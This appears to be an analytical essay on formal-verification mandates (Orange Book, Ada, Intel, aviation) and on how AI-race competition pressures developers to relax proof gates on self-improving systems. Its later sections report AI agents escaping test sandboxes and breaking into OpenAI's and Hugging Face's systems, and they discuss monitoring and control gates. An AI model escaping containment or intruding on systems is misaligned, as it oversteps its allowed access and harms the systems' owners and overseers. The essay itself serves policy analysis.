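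Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. Lipner cancelled one of the main A1 projects and so is not a neutral judge, but the evaluation figures support the claim that demand was weak. By the late 1990s, security researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Nearly all of those products were rated in the lower classes, so this finding is little evidence of whether the proofs behind an A1 rating worked.

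### The Ada mandate

The Pentagon's other requirement concerned Ada, a programming language developed for the military. An Ada compiler rejects some mistakes that a C compiler accepts. For example, if a programmer declares distances and times as separate types, the compiler rejects a program that adds one to the other. Using Ada does not prove that a program is correct, however, so it is a much weaker gate than a proof requirement.

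In 1983 the Pentagon required Ada for new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its other software. It wanted to replace an estimated 450 languages and dialects, which made programs hard to maintain. Projects needed a waiver to use another language.

Contractors and military programmes bore much of the cost. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), good Ada compilers did not appear until several years after the language's 1980 debut, and the first ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C and C++ had cheaper compilers and far more programmers. In a review of more than 1,000 mentions of programming languages and tools in job advertisements, C and C++ each accounted for over 23%, and Ada for under 3%. Vendors of databases and networking software usually supported C first. Ada support could arrive months or years later and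 often cost more.

Many projects ignored the rule. The Pentagon granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the time of the study. Yet in 1994, C, which had never been on the approved list, accounted for 22% of the mission-critical code written in languages of Ada's general type, compared with 33% for Ada. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the rule, but the council concluded that many projects had evaded the waiver process. Other managers used Ada where it was a poor choice because they feared that asking for a waiver would make them look bad.

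The National Research Council recommended keeping the requirement to use Ada for weapons and other warfighting software, where it found that Ada produced better software at a lower lifetime cost. It also recommended either spending about $15 million a year on Ada tools or dropping the requirement entirely. The evidence for Ada's advantage was incomplete, and the committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products. Paige (1997), an assistant secretary of defense, ended the requirement for all software in an April memo, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*.

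The Pentagon had helped weaken its own Ada mandate. It planned to cut its support for the language from $10 million a year to almost nothing, even though no commercial sponsor was likely to take its place. The Pentagon's share of the software market had also shrunk as commercial software grew, so it had less influence over the tools that vendors made. The mandate itself may have put programmers off Ada. The trade journalist John Keller reported that an executive at an Ada supplier hoped removing the mandate would make programmers less hostile, and Kempe (1997) quotes Paige as saying that Ada would "compete better without the mandate".

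Ada remained in use in aircraft, trains and other systems where failures are dangerous. Years later the chip maker Nvidia chose SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proofs, for some of its security-critical software, although no government required it to.

### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made mistakes in division. A table in the chip lacked five entries, so 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The Los Angeles Times article *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reports that Intel had known about the problem since the summer but disclosed this only after a mathematics professor publicised the flaw. At first the company questioned customers about whether they needed a new chip. On 20 December, Intel (1994) announced that any concerned owner could have a replacement.

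Intel's *1994 Annual Report* puts the cost of replacing and writing off the processors at $475 million before tax. It also reports that sales of Pentium computers kept setting records during the crisis, so customers did not switch to rivals in large numbers. Intel's main loss arose because it could not repair the chips with a software update.

Intel's engineers trace their focus on verifying arithmetic to this bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* that full formal verification of the part of the chip that carries out instructions had by then been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. Their method runs a simulated circuit on symbols instead of particular numbers. A test of an adder might check that 3 + 5 gives 8, while a symbolic run checks that *a* + *b* is right for every *a* and *b* at once.

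*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. For this processor, launched in 2008, Intel made proof the main way to check the part that performs calculations, which carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. Engineers still ran some early tests but dropped the large-scale random testing that Intel normally relied on.

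Testing a chip before manufacture is unusually difficult. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs. The simulated Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real one, so all the simulation Intel's large server farm could do before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the finished chip's running time.

The proofs took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. An ordinary testing team would have been about the same size or slightly smaller, so the proofs added little to the cost of checking the chip. Even if all 20 person-years had been extra, they would have cost $6 million at a hypothetical $300,000 each. The proofs would have paid for themselves if they reduced the chance of another $475 million charge by about 1.3 percentage points.

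The design kept changing during the project, so Intel reran a selection of the proofs on the latest version every night and all of them every week. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for sale. One came from a gap in the specification and another from an error in how two parts of the chip were meant to work together. The third was in logic that the team had not yet verified, because Intel sent the design to the factory without waiting for every proof to be complete.

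### Aircraft, engines and the cost of certification

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough to fly. The standard sets stricter requirements where a failure would do more damage. For software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, developers must test that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

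For example, a program might apply the brakes if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot presses the pedal or the automatic brakes are on. Four tests are enough to cover this rule:

| On the ground | Pedal pressed | Automatic brakes on | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, the first and third differ only in the pedal, and the last two differ only in the automatic brakes. A large program contains thousands of decisions, and developers must also trace each test to a written requirement.

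DO-333, a supplement to the standard, explains how developers can use proofs in place of some tests and reviews, though they still need to run tests on the actual hardware. Airbus had already replaced tests of individual routines with proofs for some A380 software. Regulators therefore require strong evidence but not necessarily proofs, and manufacturers use proofs where they are a cheaper way to provide that evidence.

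This arrangement has lasted because an airline cannot legally fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, however cheap it is. All airliner manufacturers face similar rules, so none can gain much by skipping the work.

Competition can still weaken other parts of certification. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A flight-control function had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software met its specification, which let it rely on a single sensor, so a proof that the code met the specification would not have prevented the crashes. Investigators for the US House of Representatives criticised both the commercial pressure on Boeing and the regulator's practice of delegating much of its work to Boeing employees.

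The CompCert compiler also depends on regulated customers. The engine maker MTU uses it to compile software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants, where the proof helps the company justify its choice of compiler to inspectors. Most other programmers don't have to justify their compiler to inspectors and can use GCC for free. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that CompCert is not an option in one of the most popular surveys of software developers.

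### What practitioners say gets in the way

Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 formal methods experts in 2020, and the experts most often chose engineers' lack of training as an obstacle to industrial use. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers at about the same time. Their respondents expected to use formal methods more in future but found them hard to use, with large systems and a shortage of skills among the main difficulties. Both surveys mostly reached people who were already interested in formal methods, so they are weaker evidence about companies that never considered using them.

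They also took place before AI agents could write large proofs. Agents now reduce the need for specialists and can handle much larger programs, but they do not remove every obstacle to adoption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections that researchers developed over ten years. Few organisations use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL, its popular unverified rival, would need changes to work with it. Firefox adopted the verified cryptography library HACL\*, but had difficulties because the library's automatically generated code did not match Mozilla's style.

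The same essay points out that the work and the benefits of verification often fall to different people. If the maintainers of OpenSSL proved it correct, everyone who uses the library would benefit, but the maintainers would do most of the work. Each company that depends on OpenSSL has a reason to wait for another company to pay for the proof. AI reduces this problem by making the proof cheaper, but someone still has to maintain it.

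### SymCrypt and Signal

Microsoft avoids several of these obstacles in verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Its engineers are rewriting the library in ordinary Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean for the proofs.

Microsoft also controls the software that uses SymCrypt. The library is already part of Windows, so customers can receive the verified code in an ordinary update without choosing it or paying extra. Microsoft pays for the proofs and would have to deal with a serious flaw in them, much as Intel pays for both its proofs and any recalls. The decision is therefore better evidence of commercial demand than a research project, although it covers a small part of Windows whose specifications are unusually precise.

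Amazon made a similar decision for a service that lets companies analyse shared data while protecting individuals' privacy. The service adds random noise to its results, and an error in the noise could reveal private information. According to Lean's developers, Amazon uses noise generators from SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. For one common kind of noise, SampCert is more than twice as fast as an unverified alternative.

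Signal has joined the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO in Signal Shot, a public project to verify its encryption protocol and Rust implementation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code has separately verified some of Signal's core protections. Signal already has millions of users, so a verified version would not have to win customers from an established product. But a plan to verify the code is weaker than a proof gate, which would also block every later change until it was proved correct.

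These decisions suggest that proofs are now affordable for important components with clear specifications, but they do not yet show what companies will do when a proof delays a feature a competitor already offers.

### What keeps a requirement in place

Intel had a strong reason to keep verifying its chips because it would have to pay for the next recall. The developer of a self-improving system can often undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, which costs far less than replacing a chip. The developer has more reason to verify a change that could leak a secret or destroy data, since restoring the old code would not reverse the damage. If the harm falls on other people, the developer may have little financial reason to prevent it unless a law or contract makes the developer pay.

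Companies have also kept using proofs where they replaced other work. Intel dropped much of its testing and Airbus dropped tests of some routines, whereas A1 vendors had to produce proofs in addition to all their other work. A self-improving system can likewise replace many correctness tests with a proof when it optimises code that must keep the same behaviour, but not when it changes a language model's weights, because useful proofs rarely exist for such changes.

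The specification has to last long enough to justify the work of writing it. New Intel processors must still run old programs, so engineers could reuse much of their verification code from one design to the next. Compilers and cryptographic routines in a self-improving system offer the same advantage, unlike components whose purpose changes every few rounds.

Checking must also keep up with changes to the product. Blacker's evaluators took five years, while Intel's computers could recheck a changed design overnight. Self-improving systems are well suited to fast checking because a proof assistant can often check a change within minutes or hours. Human inspectors could not keep up with an agent like GPT-6 Astra, which built about 100 proved versions of CompCert in a day. A regulator would therefore have to approve the specification and the gate, rely on the gate to check individual changes,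 and review again when the developer wanted to alter the specification or the gate.

Aviation rules work partly because regulators can stop an uncertified aircraft from carrying passengers. A developer can run a self-improving system inside its own data centre without selling anything, so an outside authority may not know which version is running. An inspector could use stored proofs to recheck the approved changes, but not to detect a change that bypassed the gate.

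Exceptions can weaken a requirement while it is still in force. Many military projects used other languages despite the Ada rule, and agencies bought systems without the security they had first requested. Software can enforce a gate more consistently by refusing to load any change that lacks a proof. This restrains the AI proposing the changes, but the developer can still switch the gate off or move code outside it. Linux developers did something similar when they added kernel functions that eBPF programs can call but the verifier does not examine.

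## Competition between AI developers and the pressure to relax the gate

A developer has most reason to switch off its gate when a rival is getting ahead without one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. How much this pressure weakens a gate depends on how much the gate slows development, how close the rivals are, and what the developer loses when a bad change gets through.

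### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter.

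Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 2, the largest possible lead in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

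Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has added a risk of ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

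*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking benefits the runner-up only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), its expected payoff if the leader wins. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* before the runner-up has a reason to overtake, which allows every precaution when the lead is big and almost none when it is very small.

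Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. The table includes a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability *x*:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | µ is low if below | Risk if µ is low | Risk if µ is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | *en* | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |
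| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |

With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
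| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is usually riskier when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or more knowledge about capabilities. But extra teams can reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

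Relaxing a verification gate speeds a team up only by as much as the gate slowed it down. If better proof tools halved that gain, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling µ. For five teams with full enmity and public capabilities, the risk would fall from 67% to 45%. Halving enmity would reduce it by the same amount. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study an agreement that the winner will share very large profits, which is one way to make losing less painful.

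### Later models and an experiment

In the 2013 model, developers run a single race with one winner, and every precaution slows them down. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that companies also have their own reasons to be safe, because customers may avoid a dangerous product and courts or regulators may punish the company that sells it. But they thought competition could make companies spend too little on safety. Some proofs make software faster, such as the one that lets the image decoder safely skip a check, and a developer gains nothing by dropping those.

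*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two 2026 models of industries where greater safety means slower progress. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster would hurt both. The firms race forever if the risk is low and stop racing if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

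This last result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found the race safest when the teams had no information, probably because the teams in their model choose only once. Firms that choose repeatedly can hold back for as long as their rivals do, but they need to see whether their rivals are holding back.

*To regulate or not* (2019) gives a simpler reason why larger groups of teams are more dangerous. They are more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which will overtake the careful ones. If each team had a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe team would be 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

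*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in the laboratory. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development during a simulated race, and their choices followed their position in the race more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. If developers behave the same way, they are most likely to relax a gate when they fall behind, even though the danger has not changed. They may behave differently, though, because companies have boards and lawyers and much more to lose than participants in an experiment.

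### How far behind a gate leaves its user

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. One can use this rate to convert the program speed lost to a gate into lost time, by treating speed as if it were a model's capability. The conversion is only illustrative, because a model that runs twice as fast cannot necessarily complete tasks twice as long.

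In 2009, programs compiled with CompCert took 12% longer to run than those compiled with GCC at -O2. A factor of 1.12 is about 0.16 doublings, or 0.6 months of progress. This is a one-time loss, and a developer might make up for it by buying 12% more computing.

A gate that lowers the rate of progress by 20% does more damage. A developer gets 12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings a year without the gate and 2.67 with it. After one year the gated developer is 0.67 doublings behind, a factor of 2<sup>0.67</sup> ≈ 1.6. Its lag grows by 2.4 months every year.

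| Effect of the gate | Rival's lead after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-off slowdown of 12% | 1.12× | 1.12× |
| Progress 20% slower | 1.6× | 4× |
| One quarter of progress 20% slower | 1.12× | 1.4× |

The bottom row is closer to what a proof gate could do today. Almost no change to a model's weights can pass such a gate, so a developer would use it only for other software. If that software accounted for a quarter of all progress, the gate would slow overall progress by 5%. After a year, the developer would be about as far behind as after the one-off slowdown.

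The lag could grow faster if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer that falls behind also has weaker AI to help it catch up. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and work done by AI probably explained most of the increase.

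### Openings in the developers' own rules

Developers can weaken a gate without removing it by requiring a narrower property, exempting some changes, accepting weaker evidence or moving work to where the gate does not apply. AI companies' published safety frameworks leave room for all of this. Much of that leeway was there from the start, so it does not prove that competition has weakened the rules.

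No leading developer has announced a proof gate for changes to a model's weights, and today's tools could hardly support one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", and even a good safety case is much weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof.

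OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the standard of evidence largely to judgement. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Under pressure, leaders could therefore accept weaker evidence without changing the framework. A proof gate is harder to relax this way, although the developer can still weaken the specification.

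The April 2025 version of the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause in 2025.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if customers can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's gate, and a company's own judgement of the "overall risk" is a weak protection when the company is losing customers.

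OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, covers models that OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally. Yet the best-known failure of 2026 began in an internal cybersecurity test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full risk. A gate that checks models only before release would not have prevented the break-ins.

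A developer can also choose too narrow a measure of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability and compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Perplexity is easy to compare, but better tools or later training could improve a model's abilities while hardly changing its perplexity.

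Competition can also weaken outside review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

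### Pauses and new checks in 2026

The July break-in led OpenAI to tighten its rules despite the competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and cut off many research programs from the internet. Before the break-in, its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Automated detectors now cover far more of this activity, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

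OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. That activity uses only part of the company's computers, so the estimate does not mean that progress is 20% slower. Even if the activity used all of them, OpenAI would need 1.2 times as much computing, which would put it about one month behind by the rough conversion above, and the gap would not grow. A two-week halt to all progress would leave a rival 9% ahead, but this pause affected only part of the work.

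In September OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from another isolated environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further checks, including one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. These are additional gates, though they rely on tests and judgement.

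Anthropic at first took a different view, saying in August that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It supported this with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Neither company stopped development altogether.

By the end of November Anthropic was slowing down too. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks for its next model. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. This wait recurs with every new frontier model, but the company can keep using its older models in the meantime.

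Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own. The difference is probably partly because a company gives up some caution when it can't count on its rivals to be as cautious. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the slowdown, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

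Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards. Many people who join Anthropic cite a particular safety practice as their reason. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that companies face commercial pressure to lower standards, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field as it pulls others along. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this is a bad bargain if even the best company's standards are far too low. Recruitment may reward visible safety practices, but applicants can't easily tell whether a company has quietly accepted weaker evidence at the gate.

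### Laws and shared limits

Some state laws apply to all large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws make it harder to relax a gate in secret, and an auditor may notice work that bypasses the gate. But the laws do not require proofs, and a developer that wants a weaker gate can often publish a weaker framework. New York's law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

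Liability could cost AI developers far more. Amodei wants them to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have followed every AI law. This would give a developer some of the motive for verification that Intel had after its faulty chips. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened and someone has traced it to the developer.

Shared limits on capability would reduce the advantage of skipping a gate. OpenAI makes this argument for its November proposal, which is meant to keep careful companies from falling behind. But according to Constantin, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that checking is essential, because companies that cannot see each other's progress find it harder to hold back.

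National rules would not remove competition from foreign developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Without one, governments may themselves weaken the rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

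### Attackers raise the price of unproved code

AI also gives developers a selfish reason to keep proof gates on some of their software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As such models spread, flaws that once went unnoticed for years become easy to find.

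Suppose a breach of a 10,000-line program would cost its owner $5 million. If the chance of a breach is 2%, the expected loss is $100,000. A proof would cost $250,000 in labour at the xv6 project's rate, so it is not worth buying. If AI attackers raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the proof pays for itself if it removes at least half the risk. Better AI provers also lower the cost of the proof.

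This argument works best for code that has a clear specification and that attackers can reach, such as the software that isolates an AI agent from the internet. OpenAI's July incident showed how much damage a failure in such software can do. Proving the software correct would slow a developer very little, because it changes less often than the models it isolates.
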